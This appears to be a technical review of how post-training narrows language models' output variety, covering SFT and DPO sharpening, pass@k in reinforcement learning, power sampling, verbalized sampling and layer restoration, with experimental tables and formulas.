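SFT reduced the spread more for non-Western countries than for Western ones. The base model's spread was about 1.2 times the human level for both groups. After SFT, it was 0.81 times the human level for the Western group and 0.43 times for the others. Applying the same exponent to every prompt would not explain this difference in the models' top answers.

Ziaei then trained models on survey responses. SFT reduced the spread of Qwen 3.5 9B's answers by 0.05 and DPO reduced it by 0.11, while the two methods reached almost the same accuracy. For the DPO version of Tülu 3, further DPO on survey data reduced the spread by 0.14. Ziaei attributes the loss to the training objective, because DPO compressed the answers and SFT on the same pool of respondents barely did. But the confidence intervals for the two Qwen results overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

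The DPO pairs could push a model towards stereotypes even if they don't favour typical text. Ziaei built on a method that pairs people from contrasting demographic groups who gave different answers to the same question. Preferring one group's answer over the other's rewards whatever sets the groups apart.

The small loss under SFT is consistent with the finding that enough survey data brings a model's variety up to the human level. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* calculated variety from the model's probabilities, while Ziaei looked only at top answers. A perfectly calibrated model that gives "agree" a 60% probability for each person in a group of similar people will still answer "agree" for all of them if it always picks the most likely option. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor with only these short descriptions would keep about 31% of the human spread.

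Ziaei also varied the temperature, up to a maximum of 1.0, and concluded that raising it doesn't bring the variety back. A temperature of 1.0 samples from the model's own distribution. Sampling this way instead of taking the top answer changed 3.7% of the survey-trained Tülu model's answers and 7.1% of Qwen's, so both distributions were very concentrated. But undoing any sharpening takes a temperature above 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher temperature would have restored the spread.

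### Is RLHF the main cause?

Part of the argument that RLHF isn't especially to blame for collapse is that its KL penalty keeps the model close to its reference policy, while ordinary SFT has no such penalty. The stage measurements support a limited version of this claim, since SFT removed more variety than DPO did on average in Olmo 3 and on poems in Tülu 3.

But the KL penalty does little to preserve variety at the usual values of $\beta$, where a 60/40 split among voters can become a 98/2 split in the model's outputs. SFT halved the diversity of Tülu 3's poems, and DPO then halved it again. The order of the stages affects this comparison, because SFT comes first and has more variety to remove. A fair test would apply each method separately to the same starting model.

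### How much typicality bias could explain

If typicality bias acts through preference training, it can directly explain at most the diversity lost at that stage. The table gives DPO's share of the total drop in embedding diversity, calculated from the published averages.

| Model and task | Total loss | DPO's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 62% | 6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 66% | 35% |
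| Olmo 3 Instruct, stories | 63% | 15% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, CNN/DailyMail news summaries | 74% | 71% |
| Tülu 3, poems | 76% | 29% |

On average, typicality bias could directly explain up to about a third of the loss of variety in these models, and only about 15% for Olmo 3's stories. The high figure for news summaries is weaker evidence than it seems, because DPO may have reduced variety there by removing many bad summaries, which is part of its purpose.

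These shares are upper limits, and the true ones are probably lower. DPO also amplifies majority taste, and its gains in quality make answers more alike. For answers about as long as those in HelpSteer, the raters' preference implied an exponent of only about 1.05 on exact texts at $\beta=0.1$. That preference could have a much larger effect on general style, which embedding diversity would partly reflect.

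The ceilings apply only to the direct effect of typicality bias, which can also enter through SFT. Olmo 3's Instruct examples included text by GPT-4, which had been through RLHF. If human raters had sharpened GPT-4, a model trained on its answers would inherit the sharpening, and the loss of variety would appear at SFT. The stage measurements can't distinguish this inherited sharpening from narrowness that the teacher models had for other reasons.

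### A diagnostic procedure

These checks assume access to the checkpoints before and after each stage of training.

1. Sample many answers per prompt from every checkpoint, with the same prompts and a temperature of 1, and keep only answers of similar quality. If most of the loss comes at SFT, compare the model's variety with that of the SFT examples. A close match points to narrow data.
2. For prompts with a short list of equally good answers, plot each answer's log-probability after preference training against its log-probability before. A slope near 1 means that this stage preserved whatever imbalance was already there. A straight line with a steeper slope supports sharpening. If one leader has pulled away from an otherwise flatter line, suspect reward maximisation with a weak or missing KL penalty.
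3. Look for reversals. If a less probable answer has overtaken a more probable one, ask raters to compare them. A clear vote for the new leader points to majority taste.
4. Across many pairs of equally good answers, regress the log-odds of the raters' votes on the gap in log-probability. Typicality bias requires a positive slope. If the votes are lopsided but unrelated to log-probability, the training amplified some other taste.
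5. Repeat the training with several random seeds. Typicality bias and majority taste should favour the same answers each time, while chance should not.
6. If the model is meant to represent a group of people, compare its variety with theirs as well as with the base model's, since the base model may have been too varied.

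## Sharpening in models trained to reason

Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Human raters don't set this reward, so a preference of theirs for typical text cannot affect it. Researchers still call the result distribution sharpening, because training seems to make the model more reliable at giving answers that the base model could already produce.

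The term covers two different changes. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward of 0 or 1 is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{c(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the sharpening formula with $\alpha=0$, so the exponent is 1. Correct answers become more probable, but any two correct solutions keep their odds against each other. A power distribution instead raises every answer's probability to a power above 1, right or wrong, and is the optimum when the reward is the model's own log-probability. The two changes look alike if a model's most probable answers are usually correct.

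Sharpening is an unwanted side effect in preference training, but researchers sharpen models deliberately for mathematics problems, where the user wants one correct answer. Karan and Du reasoned that if reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, then sampling from a sharpened version of that model should bring the same benefit without further training.

### Pass@k and the signature of sharpening

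Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

In practice, researchers sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random $k$ of them include at least one correct answer, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. They then average this over problems.

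Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts, and training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. With seven attempts per problem, however, the base model averages 52% and the trained model 50%. With 50 attempts, the base model reaches 99.5%, while the trained model stays at 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained on checkable answers solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

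More attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. Luck therefore doesn't explain the base model's success on these questions.

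Luck is even less of a concern in formal theorem proving, where software checks every step. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a prover model with GRPO. It had a clearly higher success rate than the starting model with up to 16 attempts, but a lower one at the largest numbers of attempts they tried, which went up to 512. They then ranked the correct proofs for each theorem by their probability before training. They found what they call rank bias, in which GRPO often raised the probability of the most probable proofs but almost never that of the rarest.

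### Why falling pass@k doesn't establish a power distribution

Pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct answers to each problem, so it doesn't measure the odds between individual answers, which the power law describes. Any change that helps on some problems and hurts on others can produce the same crossing curves.

The training objective doesn't predict a fall at all. At the optimum for a reward of 0 or 1, a success rate of $p$ becomes

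$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the optimal policy solves a problem 36% of the time if the original model solved it 1% of the time. The success rate rises on every problem that the model sometimes solved, so pass@k rises for every $k$. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy solves all of these problems on every attempt. A fall in pass@k on the training problems therefore means that training did not reach the optimum, while a fall only on new problems means that the improvement did not generalize.

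He and colleagues likewise attribute rank bias to the optimiser, since GRPO's objective doesn't favour probable proofs. GRPO limits how much an answer's probability can rise from one batch of samples. When they made several updates per batch, the common proofs reached this limit and the later updates raised the probability of rarer ones. They also reduced the reward for common correct proofs by up to 25%. A model trained with both changes solved 8,065 of 9,600 training problems in one pass, compared with 7,860 for standard GRPO and 7,707 for the untrained model. These runs also had a stronger KL penalty, but that alone hadn't improved results much with many attempts per problem.

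GRPO also learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this often happens with the problems a model most needs to learn from. Updates from other problems change the same weights and may make success on these hard problems less likely.

A power distribution doesn't always lower pass@k. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards power distributions, an exponent of 1.5 improved pass@k at large $k$, while higher exponents reduced it. A more direct test of whether training sharpens a model into a power distribution would be to check whether the gaps in log-probability between correct solutions to the same problem all grow by the same factor.

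### Karan and Du's power sampler

Sampling exactly from a power distribution is impractical because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities, so the constant cancels. With an exponent of 4, their sampler works as follows:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens from the base model at a temperature of 1/4.
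2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything after it, which gives a candidate $y'$ to replace the current text $y$.
3. Accept the candidate with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y')^{4}\;q(y\mid y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{4}\;q(y'\mid y)}\right\},$$
where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of producing $y'$ from $y$ in step 2. Otherwise keep $y$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add another block and start again from step 2, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

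The $q$ terms correct for the bias of low-temperature sampling towards some candidates. Most of the ratio then cancels, leaving the product of the $Z_t$ along the new text divided by the product along the old, where $Z_t$ is the sum of the fourth powers of all the next-token probabilities at position $t$. $Z_t$ is 1 when the next token is certain and smaller otherwise, so the sampler tends to keep text in which the next token was predictable at every step.

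The table gives accuracy on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (multiple-choice science), with one final answer per problem.

| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
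| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 25.2 points, but lowering the temperature alone raised it by 19.4. The GRPO models had also been trained only on mathematics, which made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming. Power sampling's 60-point lead over GRPO on programming with that model is therefore due as much to GRPO's poor result as to the sampler's good one.

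With more than one attempt per problem on MATH500, power sampling scored well above GRPO, and the base model matched power sampling only when the number of attempts, $k$, was large. GRPO's answers were also more concentrated than power sampling's at the highest log-probabilities under the base model.

On MATH500, the sampler generates nearly nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer contains. *Scalable Power Sampling* replaces the repeated rewriting with an estimate of the look-ahead factor for each candidate token. This change made sampling more than ten times faster, and accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's.

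### When sharpening makes answers more accurate

Sharpening favours probable answers, so it improves accuracy only if correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones. In work on adaptive power sampling, Xiao and colleagues measure this difference with the self-reward gap, the mean log-probability of correct answers minus that of wrong ones under the current sharpened distribution. By their formula for a group's share, more sharpening raises accuracy while this gap is positive and lowers it while the gap is negative.

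Suppose a model gives the only correct solution 40% of the time and each of six wrong solutions 10% of the time. The gap is $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, and an exponent of 2 raises accuracy from 40% to 73%. If instead the six solutions at 10% are correct and the one at 40% is wrong, the gap is −1.39 nats and the same exponent lowers accuracy from 60% to 27%.

The gap can also change sign. In a third case, two correct solutions have 25% each, one wrong solution has 30%, and four other wrong solutions have 5% each.

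| Case | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=4$ | $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer at 40% | 40% | 73% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| One wrong answer at 40% | 60% | 27% | 2% | below 0.001% |
| Two correct at 25%, one wrong at 30% | 50% | 56% | 49% | 24% |

In the third case, sharpening at first mainly removes the four rare wrong solutions. Once they are nearly gone, it mainly favours the wrong solution at 30%. Xiao and colleagues show that the gap changes at a rate equal to the variance of log-probability among correct answers minus the variance among wrong ones. The correct solutions in the third case have no variance, so the gap shrinks throughout. With a very large exponent, the model always solves a problem if its most probable answer is correct and never solves it otherwise.

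The best exponent therefore differs between problems. Xiao and colleagues tried exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 problems. Average accuracy was 17 percentage points lower with an exponent of 4 for every problem than with the best exponent for each, and 13 points lower with an exponent of 2. These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

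Their adaptive method has no access to the correct answers, so it uses agreement between samples. It raises the exponent when answers that agree with the others have higher log-probabilities, and reduces it when they have lower ones. On MATH500, the method scored 81.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at a fixed exponent of 4. Part of this gain may come from voting, since the adaptive method returns the most common answer among many samples. Agreement is also unreliable on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong.

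### Do the gains come from the power distribution?

Talwar and colleagues argue that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In their tests of Metropolis-Hastings, higher exponents made the sampler reject almost all less probable text, so it got stuck instead of exploring.

They found a similar problem with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial answers at once and periodically replaces low-weight ones with copies of high-weight ones. With 64 partial answers and an exponent of 4, the effective number of partial answers fell to about eight within 64 tokens. The final answers had only six distinct beginnings.

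If these samplers simply find probable answers, a cruder search should do nearly as well. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-N, which generates several low-temperature answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. In a second version, they kept and copied the four most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens. They also trained models directly towards the power distribution. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

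| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Training towards the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Best-of-N with copying recovered most of the sampler's gain on all three models. Training matched the power distribution more closely, but this didn't always produce better answers. Training gave the best scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including 41.0% on GPQA compared with 35.9% for ordinary sampling. For Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than the cruder searches on MATH500, and it made the Qwen base model's answers too short to be useful.

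Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, argue that the problem lies in the sampling rather than the target distribution. They found an error in Karan and Du's implementation, which regenerates text only up to its current length, so an answer can get shorter but never longer again. Their sampler removes this restriction and runs several copies with different exponents. Copies with low exponents explore more widely and can swap their text with higher-exponent copies.

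With Qwen3-8B on MATH500, the original power sampler scored 82.2%, below ordinary sampling at 83.9%. The new sampler scored 88.0% and GRPO scored 86.4%. Running the same number of copies without swaps and keeping the most probable answer gave 86.0%, so selection alone explains about half of the improvement over ordinary sampling. The swaps added the rest, though they may help by finding more probable answers rather than matching the power distribution.

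Potraghloo and colleagues had more success with training than Talwar and colleagues did. At a temperature of 1/4, their training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 70.1% to 78.5%. At a temperature of 1, the share of problems solved in four attempts rose from 82.0% to 88.5%, so the model wasn't just repeating the same answers. Their method corrects for the advantage of stopping early, and the token-level slopes they measured stayed well below the target exponent of 4. The gains are therefore good evidence that moderate sharpening with a safeguard on length helps, but not that sharpening to the exact power distribution does.

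They also compared their method with GRPO, using the same starting model and number of training steps. Theirs scored 3.75 points higher on MATH500, a difference of less than two standard errors. In 39% of GRPO's groups, every answer had the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. When they applied their method to another model that had already been trained with GRPO, its MATH500 score rose from 64.0% to 73.3%. That GRPO run had evidently left much of the benefit of sharpening unused.

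### Task reward compared with sharpening

A sampler and a trained model differ in both objective and method. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used the same reinforcement learning procedure for several objectives. One rewarded only correct answers, and another rewarded only log-probability under the starting model. A third targeted a power distribution, and a fourth combined a power distribution with a reward for correctness.

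On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 58.3%. Rewarding correctness raised this to 66.9%. Rewarding log-probability raised it to 63.5% at the best checkpoint, but accuracy had fallen to 19.6% by the end of training. The log-probability reward kept rising, so the fall was due to the choice of reward rather than a failure to optimise it. Much of the problem was that short answers have an advantage in total log-probability. When Mittal and colleagues trained on texts of a fixed length, accuracy was still 60.0% at the end.

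Rewarding log-probability without a KL penalty is an extreme form of sharpening, since the optimal policy always gives the most probable answer. But training towards a power distribution with a finite exponent was also unstable, particularly for larger exponents. Adding a reward for correctness made training more stable and the model more accurate.

Sharpening did better as a sampling method on the easier problems. Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step, scored 69.2% on MATH500 using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without further training, higher than the model trained on correctness. On harder competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both beam search and power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, and training on correctness did best. This would follow from the self-reward gap if the model's most probable answers to hard problems were often wrong.

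Rewarding correctness also improved pass@k on those competition problems, unlike in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, so training on checkable answers doesn't have to reduce pass@k. But because the starting model had already been through post-training, the result doesn't show that the trained model solves more problems than its base model.

### The sharpening tax

Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, extended the comparison to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as shopping on a simulated website. They compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks, with up to 128 attempts per task. To summarise each pass@k curve up to a budget of $K$ attempts, they compare its end point with its average height before that. If $m$ is the mean of pass@k for all $k$ from 1 to $K-1$, the summary is

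$$S(K)=\frac{\text{pass@}K-m}{1-\text{pass@}1}.$$

$S(K)$ measures how much a model benefits from retries. The sharpening tax is $S(K)$ for the base model minus $S(K)$ for the post-trained model. In the example with two problems, $S(50)$ is 0.197 for the base model and 0.002 for the post-trained model, so the tax is 0.195.

The tax was positive at 128 attempts in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. But a positive tax doesn't always mean a model solves fewer tasks. If training had raised the success rate from 10% to 50% on both problems in the example, the tax would still be 0.156, because the trained model would need fewer retries.

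The counts of solved tasks are clearer evidence of a loss. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the Gemma 4 31B base model solved 87.6% of tasks on some but not all of its 128 attempts, compared with 30.0% for the post-trained version. The share solved on every attempt rose from zero to 26.0%, but the share never solved also rose, from 12.4% to 44.0%.

A power distribution with a large exponent would push tasks to these two extremes. Any other training that made a model repeat one approach to each task, whether or not it worked, would do the same. Oh and colleagues prove that collapsing to one approach reduces the benefit of retries, but their proof assumes the collapse, whatever its cause. The developers haven't fully disclosed how they trained these models, and supervised fine-tuning may account for part of the change.

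Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a simple system prompt and a less strict format for using tools. On one benchmark, this raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard set-up, because the new prompt and format made them perform worse.

Raising the temperature of a post-trained model improves pass@k but lowers pass@1. Oh and colleagues therefore adjust the temperature during training, separately for each task. They keep a running estimate of the model's success rate on the task, giving recent attempts more weight, and draw a plausible value $\hat p$ from the uncertainty around it. With a target success rate $\tilde p$ and a constant $\tau$ above 1, the temperature for the next group of attempts is

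$$T=\begin{cases}\tau^{(\tilde p-\hat p)/\tilde p} & \text{if }\hat p\le\tilde p,\\[4pt] \tau^{(\tilde p-\hat p)/(1-\tilde p)} & \text{if }\hat p>\tilde p.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=1.5$ and a target of 50%, a task that the model never solves gets a temperature of 1.5, and one that it always solves gets 0.67. The higher temperature should produce occasional successes on hard tasks. If it raised the success rate on a task from 1% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight attempts included both a success and a failure would rise from 8% to 34%, so more groups would give GRPO a training signal.

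They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two puzzle games, with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives averages over five runs, with fixed-temperature results first and adaptive-temperature results second.

| Game and algorithm | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Pass@128 before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, PPO | 46.5% → 61.1% | 55.0% → 69.7% | 76.6% |
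| Sokoban, GRPO | 36.5% → 39.1% | 55.3% → 72.5% | 76.6% |
| FrozenLake, PPO | 63.7% → 65.0% | 74.1% → 80.0% | 89.1% |
| FrozenLake, GRPO | 63.4% → 67.3% | 77.8% → 81.2% | 89.1% |

The adaptive temperature improved both measures in every case, so a model can keep more of its range without losing accuracy on single attempts. Pass@128 still stayed 4 to 9 percentage points below its level before training.

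## Restoring variety in a sharpened model

Raising a positive probability to a power never makes it zero, so a sharpened model can still produce every answer its reference policy could. Changing the prompt is the easiest way to reach the rare ones, since changing the weights or the training takes more access and work.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method called verbalized sampling. They ask the model for five possible responses to the user's request, each with a numerical probability. They also tell it to sample the responses at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, for example from responses with a probability below 0.10. The request, such as a short story about a bear, stays the same. In one variant the model thinks step by step first, and in another it gives five more responses in each new turn.

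According to the distribution-sharpening model, RLHF collapses a language model's output towards the mode, or most probable completion, which depends on the prompt. The mode is a single joke when the prompt asks for one, but a whole list when it asks for five. Lists in ordinary text seldom repeat an item, so even the most typical list should contain five different jokes.

The proof assumes total collapse: for any prompt, the aligned model puts all its probability on one completion. Three claims follow.

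1. A request for one answer always returns the reference policy's most probable answer.
2. A request for a list always returns the same list. Picking from it at random gives, at best, equal probabilities to the answers on it.
3. A request for a list with probabilities can reproduce the reference policy's distribution, provided that the list covers every answer, the stated probabilities are right, and the user picks answers in proportion to them.

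In the fruit example, a totally collapsed model would answer apple every time. A list of all four fruits would give each a 25% chance, as an exponent of 0 would. A list with accurate probabilities would restore the original 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, as an exponent of 1 would.

The third claim is only about what is possible, because its proof constructs a completion that states the right probabilities without showing that a model would write it. Zhang and colleagues add that if every stated probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the resulting distribution is also within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution. But the sharpening formula doesn't imply that $\varepsilon$ is small, and a list of five answers can't include every possible joke about coffee.

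Assuming total collapse also goes well beyond what the formula supports, because it would require an infinite $\gamma$. The justification is that repeated samples usually return the same completion. That may be true of a short joke, but samples have many more chances to differ in a list of five. Under total collapse, a hundred requests for five jokes would return the same five jokes every time.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, came close to creating this condition. They ran models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so that repeating a prompt should give the same output. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of different responses calculated from embeddings, and counted only responses above a quality threshold. On chat prompts, greedy decoding lowered the score of verbalized sampling by 37% for GPT-OSS 120B,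 44% for Qwen3.5-27B and 57% for Inkling Large. Much of the method's variety therefore comes from differences between one list and the next, which a totally collapsed model couldn't produce. (On stories the score fell by 86 to 100%, but mainly because greedy decoding often led to nonsense.)

In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Zhang and colleagues add that asking for a distribution relieves the pressure to give a single typical answer. This explanation doesn't require total collapse.

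### How much variety comes back

Zhang and colleagues compared prompts for writing poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses for each topic or opening. The list prompts and verbalized sampling produced five responses per call. The table gives embedding diversity averaged over models, and people's ratings of how different two responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | Direct prompt | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
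|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding diversity | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, embedding diversity | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, embedding diversity | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of a direct prompt, and people noticed the difference on all three tasks.

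Verbalized sampling kept the diversity of Tülu 3's poems at around 30% after every stage of post-training, whereas DPO halved the diversity of direct answers. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct prompting.

Given these figures, verbalized sampling must do something other than reverse sharpening. If DPO had raised the SFT model's distribution to a power, undoing that power would restore diversity only to the SFT model's 20.8%. Verbalized sampling went well past this, and it also improved the SFT model, which hadn't yet had any preference training.

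The standard prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Average scores fell by 4.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.7 points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a scale where poems typically scored in the 60s. The smaller models also gained less diversity, 6.4 percentage points compared with 9.6 for the larger ones. When the models reasoned step by step first, the smaller ones lost almost no quality and the larger ones gained 1.6 points.

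Users can combine verbalized sampling with a higher temperature. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and verbalized sampling gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than direct or list prompts. Users can also adjust the probability threshold, even where they can't change the decoding settings. Lowering it from 1 to 0.001 made Gemini 2.5 Flash's output more varied on all three tasks.

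### Plain lists do much of the work

Asking only for five responses achieved 59 to 89% of the full prompt's gain in embedding diversity. In human ratings, it achieved 93% of the gain on jokes, but only 35% on poems and 6% on stories. The rest of the prompt seems to matter more for longer texts.

The proof doesn't explain this extra gain. Its second and third claims differ only when someone picks answers in proportion to the stated probabilities, but the creative-writing scores weight all 30 responses equally. The longer prompt must therefore change what the model writes. The cause might be the request for probabilities, or it might be the instruction to sample at random or from the tails, which a plain list prompt lacks.

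Plain lists often did better in tests by another group, Geng and colleagues, who generated 256 or 512 responses per prompt, depending on the model. They counted only responses whose quality score was at least 95% of the average for direct responses to the same prompt. The table gives Vendi scores.

| Model and task | Direct prompt | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, chat | 1.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
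| GPT-5.5, chat | 1.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, chat | 2.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| Inkling Large, chat | 2.8 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, stories | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5, stories | 5.3 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, stories | 6.3 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Inkling Large, stories | 6.4 | 3.7 | 6.7 |

Lists did best on chat and on captions for image generation, while verbalized sampling did best on stories. Geng and colleagues think lists did so well partly because they tuned the number of responses per list, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for probabilities.

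For stories, verbalized sampling raised GPT-OSS's score from 6.5 to 9.1 when no quality threshold was applied. The gain almost vanished with the threshold, because only 25% of the stories produced by verbalized sampling passed, compared with 75% of the directly prompted ones.

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of prompt, using Llama 8B and GPT-4o. Verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain instruction to list all valid answers.

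Asking a model for a distribution produces far more variety than asking for one answer at a time. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that a single request for a distribution produced 35 travel destinations, while 300 requests for one destination produced only two different ones. The distributions had an entropy of about 4 bits, equivalent to about 16 equally likely destinations.

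### Does this success support the sharpening model?

The results are strong evidence that aligned models can still produce many answers that they rarely give when asked directly. Sharpening predicts this, but so does any account in which training changes a model's most likely answer without erasing the others. A model trained to match majority taste would still be able to list the minority's choices, and a model fine-tuned on narrow data may still retain alternatives from pretraining.

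Geng and colleagues suggest that the variety comes from following instructions, an explanation that doesn't involve raters. The earlier items on a list are in the model's context as it writes the next one, so a capable model can avoid repeating them. This would also explain why larger models gained more from verbalized sampling.

Their own method, Gacha Decoding, extends this idea. For a story, the model first names four decisions, such as the setting and the main character. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far. After the last decision, it proposes eight overall plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the story. With this method, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a Vendi score of 11.8 on stories and 13.1 on chat, well above any of its scores in the table.

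The random number generator was essential. When Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists instead, its chat score in a smaller test fell from 10.6 to 5.3 because the model favoured options near the middle. An external draw gives every listed option the same chance. Geng and colleagues found that with an external draw, even greedy decoding reduced variety by at most 10%.

The method requires seven model calls per story and produces more bad answers in chat. An AI judge accepted 80% of Opus 4.8's chat responses with the method, compared with 95% with direct prompting. For GPT-OSS, the share fell from 92% to 64%. Story quality rose for both models.

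A test to distinguish sharpening from rival explanations would use an open model and a fixed list of equally good answers, such as the fifty states. If verbalized sampling recovers the reference policy and direct prompting sharpens it, then raising all the stated probabilities to the same power should reproduce how often the model gives each answer when prompted directly. The stated probabilities should also match the reference policy's own, and greater variety alone would not show that either condition holds.

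### Putting back some of the base model's layers

Someone who has the weights of both the base model and the trained model can mix them. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced one continuous block of a trained model's layers with the corresponding layers of its base model. The hybrid is the same size as the trained model and takes no more compute to run.

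To choose the block of layers, they asked the model for random digits and letters within a given range. Every valid answer is equally good and one token long, so the model's probabilities show both how evenly it spreads its choices and how often it answers outside the range. They took the block that gave the highest entropy over valid answers while keeping the total probability of those answers to at least 90% of the trained model's. The search took up to an hour on one GPU and selected six layers for Llama 3.1 8B, 16 for Qwen2.5 7B and 11 for Gemma 2 9B.

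The same blocks also raised embedding diversity across poems, stories and jokes by an average of 42.5%, while quality fell by 2.1%. Zhang, Wang and Soh also tested questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, and sampled 128 answers to each. The table gives the share of the correct answers that each model named at least once.

| Model | Trained model | With verbalized sampling | With restored layers | With both |
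|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 37% | 46% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 25% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 19% | 31% | 36% |

Restoring layers also reduced accuracy less than verbalized sampling did, or by about the same amount. For Gemma, the proportion of correct answers fell from 99.4% to 97.8% with restored layers and to 92.6% with verbalized sampling. Accuracy depends on which block is restored. Restoring the last 16 layers of Qwen instead reduced the proportion of correct answers from 99.9% to 69.5%.

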